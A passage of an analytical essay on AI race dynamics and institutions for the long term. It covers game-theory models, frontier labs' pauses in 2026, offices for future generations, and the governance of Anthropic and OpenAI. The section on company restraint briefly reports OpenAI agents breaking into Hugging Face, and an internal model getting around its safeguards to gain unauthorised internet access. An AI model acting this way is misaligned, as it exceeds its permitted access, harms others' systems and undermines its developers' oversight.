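The disaster also no longer cancels out if one side is safer. If the rival's chance of success were 90% instead of 80%, coming second would mean a loss of only 100, and the country should let the rival win. If it were 70%, the loss would be 300, and the case for deploying first would be stronger than before. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the disaster, so the developers who fear AI most may race hardest if each believes it is the safest. Tan says Amodei, Altman and Musk have all justified their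 companies this way, though at most one of the companies can be the safest.

A country that can verify that its rival is years away from deploying can take its time. But Tan warns that monitoring could backfire late in the race, because a country that sees its rival about to launch may rush out an unsafe system. He therefore wants to combine monitoring with an agreement to share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the loser about 44% of the prize would remove any advantage in coming first. He also suggests making developers put up money that they would lose if they deployed an uncertified system.

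Coming second may not be as bad as Tan assumes. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic still raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. For now, second place in the commercial race is worth a great deal, but that could change if one company built an AI that improved itself too fast for anyone to catch up.

### The RAND version of the race

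*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, describes an earlier stage of the race, in which two countries each choose between a careful path to AGI and a fast one. The fast path makes a country more likely to win, but if either country takes it, both face the added danger.

Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the country that gets it first and 20 to the other. If both countries are careful or both are fast, each has an equal chance of getting it first. If only one is careful, it has a one-in-four chance of beating the fast one. The table shows a country's expected value in each case.

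| Shared cost | Both careful | Fast against a careful rival | Careful against a fast rival | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| 50 | 60 | 30 | −10 | 10 |

With a shared loss of 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by going fast whatever its rival does, so both go fast and get 50 instead of the 60 they would get if both stayed careful. With a shared loss of 50, each does best by copying its rival, so both can stay careful if each trusts the other to do the same. A larger danger therefore makes cooperation easier, the opposite of Tan's result.

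The two models differ less than this suggests. Against a fast rival, going fast is better by 20 in both rows of the table, because the country will bear the shared cost either way and that cost cancels out, as it does in Tan's model. Abraham and colleagues let each country choose whether to start racing, while Tan assumes that both are already racing.

The RAND report also considers a race in which AGI could arrive in any of many rounds. Suppose the shared cost is 10, progress along the way is worth the same on either path, and if one country cheats, both go fast from then on. Cheating brings 70 if AGI arrives in that round, but only 50 if it arrives later. Staying careful brings 60, so both countries should stay careful as long as the chance of AGI in each round is below one-half.

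A round here is the time it takes to notice that a rival has cheated, so cooperation becomes easier if countries can detect cheating quickly, and harder as AGI gets closer. Short tenure could also encourage cheating, because a leader who will be gone by the next round and doesn't care what happens afterwards compares only the 70 with the 60.

### What the companies gave up in 2026

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This fits Tan's model well, since a company without a lead would expect a pause to let a rival win without making anyone safer.

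Anthropic held back one model, Mythos, from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result. In June the company proposed a worldwide arrangement for slowing or pausing AI development. Scientific American reported that leading developers would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he didn't think the proposal was genuine.

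OpenAI slowed down after an accident. In July, hundreds of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in one type of training for models it planned to release, and said its largest planned training run was on hold. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts this with Meta, which was speeding up. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

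In September an internal OpenAI model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models, which it says hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Later that month it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

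These pauses count against Tan's prediction that "warning shots", disasters too small to end the race, won't slow it down, because OpenAI stopped some of its work while its competitors carried on. But an AI that breaks into other companies' computers also exposes its developer to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. Those losses fall on the developer alone, so they don't cancel out. The pauses therefore show that developers will slow down to avoid harm to themselves, but not that they would to avoid a disaster everyone shares.

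On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking for an extra year or two to make AI safe. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating the pace of development among democracies, and eventually working with China. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support, that Altman promised OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and that China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

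Agreeing with an essay requires no action. Letting evaluators into a company goes further if they can see enough to tell whether it is keeping its promises, because rivals could then trust each other a little more.

In the November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said Anthropic would use the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour fits human intentions. Anthropic has already moved dozens of employees to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to help build more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

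Amodei calls six weeks "substantial", since American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. By those figures, the delay uses up roughly a tenth to a quarter of the lead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic might therefore lose about as much progress in six weeks as it would have lost in twelve weeks a year earlier, though its smaller research projects are continuing. The delay is still a small part of the extra year or two Amodei had asked for.

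Outsiders can't easily check the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company itself decides when the safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in October, in the document it filed before selling shares. The blog accepts that the delay is probably real, because a false statement in that document could have legal consequences. Meanwhile, Anthropic released new models on 9 November.

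Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, although index funds also had to buy them that day. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor quoted by UA.News, suggests that slowing down might even help AI companies financially, because each new generation of models costs much more than the last. If he is right, the delay is weaker evidence that Anthropic gave up money for safety.

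The largest sacrifices were holding back Mythos, OpenAI's pauses and the shelved release. Anthropic's six-week delay was probably a sacrifice too, but a much smaller one. All of these acts of restraint were temporary, and none required a company to let a rival win. One would expect as much from developers with a small lead who are willing to give up some of it. Companies may also find it hard to do more together, because an agreement between competitors to slow down could break antitrust law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

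### What the governments agreed to

President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and, according to Alberto, said that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI and signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though outside auditors could make later promises easier to check.

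A few days earlier, after Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the White House announced regular AI talks with China and a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next talks were due by November. That month the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik. Bessent also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

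Neither government agreed to slow down. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes the technology analyst Paul Triolo as saying that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought these limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

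The channel may still be useful. If an AI agent in one country accidentally shut down hospitals in the other, a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. Regular contact might also help each government judge whether the other would hold back, which matters a lot in both Tan's and RAND's models. But the channel doesn't let either side verify how close the other is to AGI.

### Does short tenure explain the race?

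Trump is in his last term, which ends in January 2029, so his refusal to slow AI down fits the finding that last-term leaders start more conflicts. Xi could stay in office for life, because China removed its limit on presidential terms in 2018, yet China is racing too. If having little time left in office were the main cause of racing, one would expect Xi to be noticeably more cautious than Trump, though two leaders are far too few to test a theory.

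The expected timing of the danger also weakens the explanation. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, ten months before Trump leaves office. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June 2026 Amodei thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" could arrive within one to two years. If either system caused a catastrophe soon after it arrived, Trump would probably still be president, and extinction would kill him even if he had left office.

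Short tenure could still matter if the danger lasts for years. Suppose a disaster is equally likely at any time in the five years from March 2028. Only a sixth of the risk would fall within Trump's term, and a president who cared only about his time in office would ignore the rest. If the period began in June 2027, about a third would fall within his term. These dates come from companies that benefit when people expect rapid progress. If the dates are a few years too early, all the danger will come after Trump has left office, and short tenure will better explain his choices.

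Short tenure explains even less about the companies. Amodei, Altman and Musk have no fixed terms and are between 41 and 55, so they are likely to live with whatever they build. Investors or directors could remove some of them for falling behind, but that pressure comes as much from competition as from short tenure.

Rivalry fits the behaviour of Altman and Amodei better. Someone who fears both a disaster and losing the race should refuse to stop alone but welcome rules that bind everyone. Both men have asked for such rules, though Amodei has been much more specific about how a government would enforce them. In Washington, rivalry has also brought together people who disagree about safety. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, quotes an Anthropic spokesperson saying that the company and Trump agree that it is important for America and its allies to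 win.

Personal gain gives developers another reason to continue. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it first sold shares to the public, so a 1% stake was worth $15 billion. The owner of that stake would lose one life in a global catastrophe, like everyone else, but would have a far larger share of the gain. A longer time horizon would not change that imbalance. Amodei seems aware of the temptation. Quartz reports that in his January essay he called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI developers use, opposes a slowdown.

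Some officials don't believe the danger is serious. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get regulations that would favour it. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) summarises Sacks's view that AI was improving gradually in a competitive market and that predictions of it destroying humanity had been wrong. An official who believes this has no reason to slow down, however long he expects to stay in office. Sacks made the accusation before the break-ins of 2026, which gave sceptics more reason to worry about losing control of AI but didn't prove that it could cause extinction.

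## Israel, Hungary and Wales: officials who speak for future generations

Presidents and chief executives answer to voters, investors and rivals, but not to people who haven't been born yet, who can't reward or remove them. Israel, Hungary and Wales each tried to make up for this by appointing an official to speak for future generations. If governments neglect the future because leaders' tenure is short, an official who never has to win an election should help.

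| | Israel | Hungary | Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 2001 | 2008 | 2016 |
| Chosen by | Parliament | Parliament | Welsh ministers |
| Strongest power | Delaying bills | Suspending administrative orders | Reviewing a public body, which has to reply |
| What happened | Ended in 2006 | Became a deputy ombudsman in 2012 | Still exists |

### Two strong offices that did not last

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, put a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, in charge of its Commission for Future Generations. According to the philosopher Iñigo González-Ricoy's *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term*, the commissioner could delay legislation that might harm future generations. When a government has to pass a budget by a fixed date, a delay can be nearly as useful as a veto, because ministers may prefer changing a bill to waiting. They may do so before anyone disputes the bill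 in public, which makes the commission's influence hard to trace.

When Shoham's term ended in 2006, the Knesset did not replace him. The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a review of the Welsh law, cites two researchers who attribute this to the office's considerable powers. Shoham and a colleague also gave the office's cost as a reason.

Hungary's commissioner, Sándor Fülöp, was responsible for protecting people's constitutional right to a healthy environment. He could suspend administrative orders and ask the Constitutional Court to act. In one of his best-known cases, his office opposed a NATO radar station planned for a hill near the city of Pécs. The Supreme Court annulled the permit in 2010, though local opponents had also fought the project. In 2012 a new constitution merged Hungary's specialist ombudsmen into one office, and the commissioner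 for future generations became a deputy with much weaker powers.

The philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill conclude in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* that offices with powers this decisive are for now "too partisan to survive an election cycle". Two cases are weak evidence for this. The Hungarian office survived the 2010 change of government, and when it shrank, the ombudsman's office for minorities shrank too, although its work did not concern the distant future.

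Weak bodies can also disappear. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment could only publish research. It produced 750 studies, and 91% of congressional staff in one survey found its reports useful, but Congress abolished it in 1995. Central banks have far more power than any office for future generations, yet they usually survive elections. Savers and businesses would notice if a government took over the central bank, but future generations, who lose most when their office closes, can't object.

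### Wales: a commissioner who can only advise

The Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 requires Welsh public bodies to set long-term objectives and to consider prevention and the needs of later generations when they make decisions. It also created a commissioner to promote this way of working. The commissioner's strongest power is to formally review a public body, which must then give evidence and reply to the recommendations but doesn't have to follow them. The commissioner can't block or delay anything. Derek Walker, the current commissioner, told the Senedd committee that the ability to carry out reviews was "not a strong power".

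His predecessor, Sophie Howe, carried out the only two such reviews so far. She said the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to make a public body act. After her December 2022 report, the Welsh Government drew up an improvement plan, according to *No time to lose* (2025), a report by Audit Wales, the country's public spending auditor.

The best-known decision linked to the Act is the cancellation of the M4 relief road, a motorway planned around Newport at a cost of more than £1 billion. Howe objected to the road at a public inquiry. The inspector recommended building it anyway, but in June 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it because of its cost and the harm it would do to protected wetlands. Howe probably strengthened the environmental case, but the cost alone gave Drakeford a reason to cancel, so it's hard to say whether she changed the result. Cancelling the road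 kept the choice open, because a later government could still build it but couldn't easily restore the wetlands once they were damaged.

The commissioner is less independent than he appears, because Welsh ministers appoint and fund him. An accounting problem also prevents him from saving money from one year to pay for a review in the next, so he may need government money to investigate the government. The committee called this unacceptable and wants the next Welsh Government to consider changing the law so that the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, appoints and funds the commissioner.

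### What ten years of the Welsh law achieved

The auditor general found in 2025 that the Act had changed conversations and some decisions but was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". Most public bodies had built their long-term objectives into their main plans, but some, including several health bodies, had left theirs "on the shelf".

Audit Wales identifies short-term funding as one reason public bodies struggle to plan for the long term. They often learn their funding only a year at a time, and sometimes late. Few councils knew how they would close their budget gaps beyond the next two years, and health boards often relied on one-off savings. Even a hospital manager who cares about people's health in 2050 may be unable to promise a prevention programme any money beyond the current financial year.

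Prevention was the weakest area. BBC News' *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner* reports that the health service had cut funding for prevention, which the commissioner called "an act of collective self-sabotage". The auditor general recommended that the Welsh Government find more ways to encourage spending on prevention, but the government rejected the recommendation.

The Welsh Future Generations Commissioner's own figures are more positive. In *Cymru Can* (2026), he told the new Welsh Government that public bodies had adopted 22% of the recommendations in his 2025 report and accepted another 30%. All 13 of the local boards that coordinate public services were assessing the risks of climate change, up from about half before the report. But of the 32 public bodies that had promised to work out how much they spend on prevention, his office was so far helping only five. These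 figures show that public bodies respond to the commissioner, but not whether people in 2050 will be better off.

Nobody has properly evaluated the Act, though the auditor general asked for a review in 2020 and again in 2025. It will be hard for any evaluation to separate the Act's effects from those of the pandemic, Brexit and tight budgets. The office costs little, about £1.6 million a year, compared with the almost £30 billion spent by the public sector it advises.

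Critics say the Act lacks strong enforcement powers. Mick Antoniw, a former legal adviser to the Welsh Government, warned that it could become a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise", the Caerphilly Observer reported. Nobody has yet used it successfully in court to overturn a public body's decision. The Senedd committee wants the government to consider letting the commissioner bring legal challenges. Howe would prefer the commissioner to go to court only when a body fails to comply with a review, because she thinks encouragement changes an organisation's culture better than penalties do.

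The office's weakness probably helped it survive, since ministers had little reason to abolish an adviser they could ignore. Its survival was also tested less than that of the other two offices, because Labour led the Welsh Government from the Act's passage until the election of May 2026. Plaid Cymru's manifesto promised to review the Act and make it produce "meaningful, measurable change", which could mean a stronger commissioner or a different law. Walker is due to serve until 2030.

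From 2026, the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, holds elections every four years instead of five. Audit Wales warned that this could lead the government to focus more on the short term.

### Few powers over dangerous technology

In September 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations. It is not legally binding and gives nobody the power to delay or block a decision. Governments agreed only to review progress during the Assembly session that begins in 2028. Since December 2024, one of the European Union's commissioners has had intergenerational fairness in his title. Like his colleagues, he can help propose laws, but he has no separate veto on behalf of future people.

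None of the three national offices is known to have changed a decision about a technology that could cause a global catastrophe. Hungary's office worked mainly on the environment. The Welsh commissioner lists AI as a focus area, but alongside food, as part of a mission on the economy. The closest example in John and MacAskill's paper is the Centre for Strategic Futures, a research unit in Singapore's government. They say it made the country more receptive to warnings about unlikely but very damaging events.

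Giving such an office more power would not automatically help. Even the Israeli office's power to delay bills would not have delayed the launch of a new AI model, because a company can launch one without a new law. An official could delay a launch only if a government already required the company to ask permission.

### Insulating decisions from elections, or binding politicians with rules

González-Ricoy distinguishes between insulating and constraining devices. An insulating device moves some authority away from elected politicians, as all three national offices did to some extent. A constraining device leaves politicians in charge but binds them to a rule that is hard to break, such as a requirement to spend the revenue from a particular tax only on flood defences.

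Officials who don't face elections are free of the pressure to win votes, but that doesn't make them care about the next century. Central bankers and judges seem to be as partisan as anyone else. An unelected official who claims to speak for future people is hard to challenge, since those people can't contradict him. He might use their supposed interests to excuse neglecting people alive today, or to divert money to a favoured project that nobody will be able to judge for decades.

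A government can reduce these dangers by giving the official a narrow task and close supervision. But close supervision by elected politicians brings back the short-term pressure that the official's independence was meant to remove. Advisory bodies raise fewer worries about democratic legitimacy because parliament can ignore or close them, but that also means they protect future people less.

Voters seem to trust rules more than independent bodies. In survey experiments that González-Ricoy cites, Jacobs and Matthews (2017) found that binding rules increased support for long-term investment, while handing the decision to an independent body had no visible effect. This fits the evidence that many voters doubt whether spending on disaster preparedness will help. Voters can check whether a government spent a flood tax on levees more easily than they can judge what an unelected official wants.

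A fixed rule gives up the option to change course if new information shows that the rule was a mistake. One answer is to tie the rule to something politicians can't easily manipulate. For example, an emissions limit could tighten automatically when climate scientists revise their estimates.

Constitutional rules are harder to repeal but also bind the people they are supposed to protect, who may want something else. González-Ricoy thinks this is less of a problem if the rules cover only basic needs. People in 2150 may not share our taste in landscapes, but they will almost certainly need clean water. The same reasoning applies to preventing human extinction, since we can think later generations should get the chance to exist without predicting what they will want.

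Hungary offers some evidence that a rule protecting future generations can outlast an official appointed to speak for them, provided judges are willing to enforce it. The commissioner lost his powers in 2012, but the constitution that took effect that year required the state to preserve natural resources for future generations. In 2018 the Constitutional Court relied on that duty to strike down a law that would have let people drill certain wells without a permit.

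González-Ricoy also gives a reason to doubt that elections are the main cause of short-sighted government. All democracies hold elections, yet some build up far more debt, invest less in education or take worse care of their forests than others. Something else, such as corruption or weak institutions, has to explain those differences. Elections could still make every democracy somewhat more short-sighted than it would otherwise be.

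### Four proposals for governments

John and MacAskill propose four reforms, and think governments could introduce three of them immediately. One is a set of research institutes inside government that choose their own topics and report on long-term dangers. Another is a futures assembly of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens who would advise the government on behalf of future generations. Governments already use temporary assemblies like this. Ireland's led to the referendum that removed the country's constitutional ban on abortion.

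Lawmakers who had to write posterity impact statements would publish the long-term effects of a bill before voting on it. A British bill introduced in the House of Lords would have required public bodies to look at least 25 years ahead or explain why they didn't need to, but it never became law. In a stricter version, legislators would have to pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. Without such a penalty, the statements could easily become paperwork, as critics say has happened in Wales.

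The last proposal, a much more radical one, would give parliament an upper house that worked only for future generations. No bill could become law without its approval. Its members would be randomly chosen citizens, perhaps with some randomly chosen experts. They would work towards measurable long-term targets, and their pensions would depend on results decades later.

This upper house could block any law even though its members are unelected. John and MacAskill answer that a random sample represents the population well, and that the elected house could block the upper house's bills in return. But the upper house could also use its veto to bargain over matters largely unrelated to the future. John and MacAskill accept that the idea is speculative and would need a political culture more concerned with the long term than any country has now.

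### Paying assembly members thirty years later

John's *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability* develops the idea of delayed pay. Randomly chosen citizens would serve in a futures assembly for one term of three to five years. About thirty years later, another assembly would decide how large a bonus they deserved. This resembles a banker's deferred bonus, but the wait is much longer, and the bonus depends on a judgement of results rather than simply on whether the bank survived.

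The bonus could encourage members to look further ahead than thirty years. Suppose the 2060 assembly decides the bonus for members who served in 2030. The 2060 members will get their own bonus in 2090, based partly on how well they judged the 2030 assembly, so they have a reason to judge it as people in 2090 would. If the 2030 members foresee this, they have a reason to care about 2090 too. The same reasoning can extend to 2120 and beyond, as long as everyone expects later assemblies to judge honestly.

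The chain can break if everyone knows when it will end. If the 2090 assembly is the last, nobody will reward its members for judging fairly. If the 2060 members expect it to hand out bonuses carelessly, they have no reason to judge carefully either, and the same reasoning applies back to the 2030 assembly. John replies that the last assembly might judge fairly anyway, as juries mostly do without a bonus. Each assembly only needs to be confident that the later ones expect the last to judge fairly.

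If the assemblies have no known end date, each can hope for a reward from its successors. But the incentives don't make the assemblies agree on what to reward, so each could give its predecessors the full bonus whatever they did and expect the same in return. John thinks members would be more likely to do their official task, partly because a corrupt assembly would risk abolition. This is plausible, since people in 2060 would be suffering from any neglect in 2030 and would have reason to object to rewarding it.

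The incentive also weakens quickly if people expect repeal. Suppose a member has an 85% chance of living another thirty years and discounts future money at 3% a year. The table shows how the risk of repeal changes the value of the bonus, and how large the bonus would have to be to outweigh a $10,000 benefit the member could get now from a short-sighted policy.

| Yearly chance of repeal | Chance the scheme lasts 30 years | Value now of a $100 bonus | Bonus needed |
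|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | $35 | $29,000 |
| 2% | 55% | $19 | $52,000 |
| 5% | 21% | $7.50 | $133,000 |
| 20% | 0.1% | $0.04 | $23 million |

The Israeli and Hungarian offices lasted four or five years at full strength, which suggests that such a body has about a 20% chance each year of being abolished or weakened. At that rate the scheme would be hopeless. John expects a purely advisory assembly to last longer, and he wants a separate body to pay the bonuses even if the assembly is abolished. But a government that abolished the assembly could abolish that body too.

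Assembly members must also care much more about their own bonus than about their predecessors', as the economist Charlotte Siegmann works out in an appendix to John's paper. With a 2% yearly repeal risk, a dollar of a member's own later bonus is worth 19 cents to her now. If she values giving a dollar to her predecessors at 10 cents, the threat of losing an equally large bonus will stop her from overpaying them. If she values it at 30 cents, her own bonus would have to be more than 50% larger than theirs. The next assembly's would then have to be larger still, and after ten assemblies the bonus would be about ninety times its original size.

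Someone also has to know which policies helped. John proposes archivists to record why each assembly acted as it did, and researchers and outside experts to advise members. He leaves open whether successors should judge an assembly by how things turned out or by what its members could have known, a choice that matters greatly for catastrophic risks.

### Why extinction costs only the bonus

Suppose a safe policy would earn each member a bonus of 50. A riskier one would make the country richer and earn a bonus of 60, but has a 1% chance of killing everyone before the bonus is due. The risky policy's bonus averages 59.4, so a member who thinks only about the bonus will choose it. If everyone dies, she loses the bonus but nobody can penalize her further, so like a shareholder with limited liability, she can lose no more than she would after an ordinary bad review.

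Members would lose their own lives too. But as with the physicists at the Trinity test, people have little self-interested reason to worry about the difference between one very small risk and another.

Survivors could discourage the gamble by judging the risk instead of the result. In this example, they would have to cut the bonus for the risky policy from 60 to about 50. But the gamble would have made them richer and harmed nobody, so they might reasonably wonder whether it had been dangerous. An assembly that had prevented a catastrophe would struggle to get credit for it, because its successors would see nothing to thank it for.

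John suggests that assemblies could use prediction markets, where people bet on future events, to set targets for the risk of extinction. Their successors would then have a figure recorded at the time. But someone who bets on extinction and wins can't collect, so traders have little reason to push the price up to the true risk.

In John's model, a social collapse ends the series of assemblies, as repeal would. He hopes the bonuses might make policymakers think a hundred to a thousand years ahead, but he leaves incentives aimed specifically at catastrophes that would permanently end civilisation to later work.

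## Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation: control without a share in the profit

None of the offices for future generations had a say in what private companies release. Two frontier developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have tried to create their own check by each letting a separate body choose some or all of the company's directors, so that the people who choose them don't profit from a risky release.

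The leader in the earlier example would accept a 17% risk because they got a much larger share of the benefit than of the loss. A leader without shares gets only an ordinary citizen's part of both, and so should accept a risk of at most 1%. Removing the shares doesn't address short tenure, impatience or ambition, however. Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI, so money can't explain much of his hurry to build AI.

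### The trustees at Anthropic

Four of the five seats on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust were filled in October 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Christopher Stubbs, a physicist; and Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, whose 1980 paper gave the rule for when to wait before making an irreversible commitment. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

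Anthropic says that its trustees have no financial stake in the company and that they choose new trustees in consultation with it. They serve one-year terms, which are very short for people whose task is to think about the long run, though their colleagues can presumably re-elect them. A trustee who hopes for a job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. The ban on a financial stake doesn't cover this incentive, though nothing suggests that it influenced Cuéllar.

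The trust acts through a single special share. This "Class T" share generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees can't manage the company or set its strategy. They can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but a board majority could.

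It is less clear that the trust would have that majority in a dispute. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an edited version of a CTV News report, says the trust elects three of the seven directors directly. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders have most of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. In a dispute, the trust and the founders could therefore each count on three votes, and each could stop the other from filling the last seat.

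Something similar happened in 2026. Directors appointed by the trust first became a majority in April, when Anthropic added Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. In May another of the trust's directors resigned, and the trust still hadn't replaced him by 7 October, according to the forum post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three trust-appointed directors out of six, and the chief executive broke ties under the company's rules at the time.

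### Who can overrule the trust

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by advisers who helped design the trust, explains that shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agreed. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power. This was a reasonable precaution for an experiment, since trustees who choose their own successors might otherwise be impossible to remove. But it also allowed shareholders to end the experiment, even though the trust was meant to restrain them.

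In October 2026, loops found no such override in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust's agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Later that month, thezvi read the S-1 and reported in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

The seven co-founders' power comes from another special share, "Class F", which they hold through a company they own. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many other shares Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculates that each founder could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and keep a say over this vote. The share lapses once the company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. Employees'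 votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, according to thezvi. This gives more votes to people who won't keep the money, although donors also want their gifts to be large.

So for now the trust shares control with people who have a lot to gain. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Dario Amodei held about 245 million ordinary shares. At the offer price of $83, they were worth about $20 billion. He and the other founders have promised to give away 80%, which would still leave him with about $4 billion.

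### Altman's dismissal and return

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money but limited their returns, and the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. The directors had no duty to increase profits. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them.

Altman was back five days later. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes this to pressure from venture capitalists, staff who held valuable equity, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Most of the directors who had dismissed Altman then left the board.

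A law firm's review concluded in 2024 that OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The dismissal therefore didn't test whether a nonprofit board would stop a dangerous release. It does show that a legal right to dismiss someone gives a board little power if the staff can take their knowledge to another company within days. The board was also poorly informed. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said they had learned of ChatGPT's release in 2022 from Twitter.

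When Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether a crisis like OpenAI's could happen there, its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it couldn't. A spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that even with all its powers, the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor whom Anthropic had consulted about the design, thought a similar crisis was still possible. If Israel was right, investors had less reason to fear such a crisis, but the trust was also less able to stop a determined chief executive.

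### OpenAI's foundation after October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It needed capital, and the Japanese investor SoftBank could cut a planned $40 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of 2025. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could have challenged the plan in court. After talks with them, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, and it completed a different recapitalisation that October.

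The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, a stake then worth some $130 billion. It can appoint and remove all of the company's directors. The attorneys general also set conditions. On questions of safety and security, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety and security committee can require precautions, up to halting a release. Its chair may attend the company's board meetings but can't be a director of the company. OpenAI must tell the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

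| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Financial stake | None | About 26% in October 2025 |
| Directors it chooses | Three of seven, and a fourth with a committee's consent | All |
| Power to halt a release | Only through its directors | Yes, through its safety committee |
| Who picks its members | Existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Existing foundation directors |

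OpenAI's foundation has much more formal power than Anthropic's trust. But when the new structure began, all but one of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so to remove that board they would have had to remove themselves. The attorneys general gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who did not also sit on the company's board.

The foundation also has a lot of money at stake. Its directors can't keep the gains themselves, but it planned to spend an initial $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI. If a delay had cut the company's value by a tenth, the foundation would have lost $13 billion based on the October figures, more than half of what it initially planned to spend. A director could sincerely see that loss as thousands of patients going without treatment. The foundation will also receive more shares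 if their price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which rewards patience only if it leads to growth.

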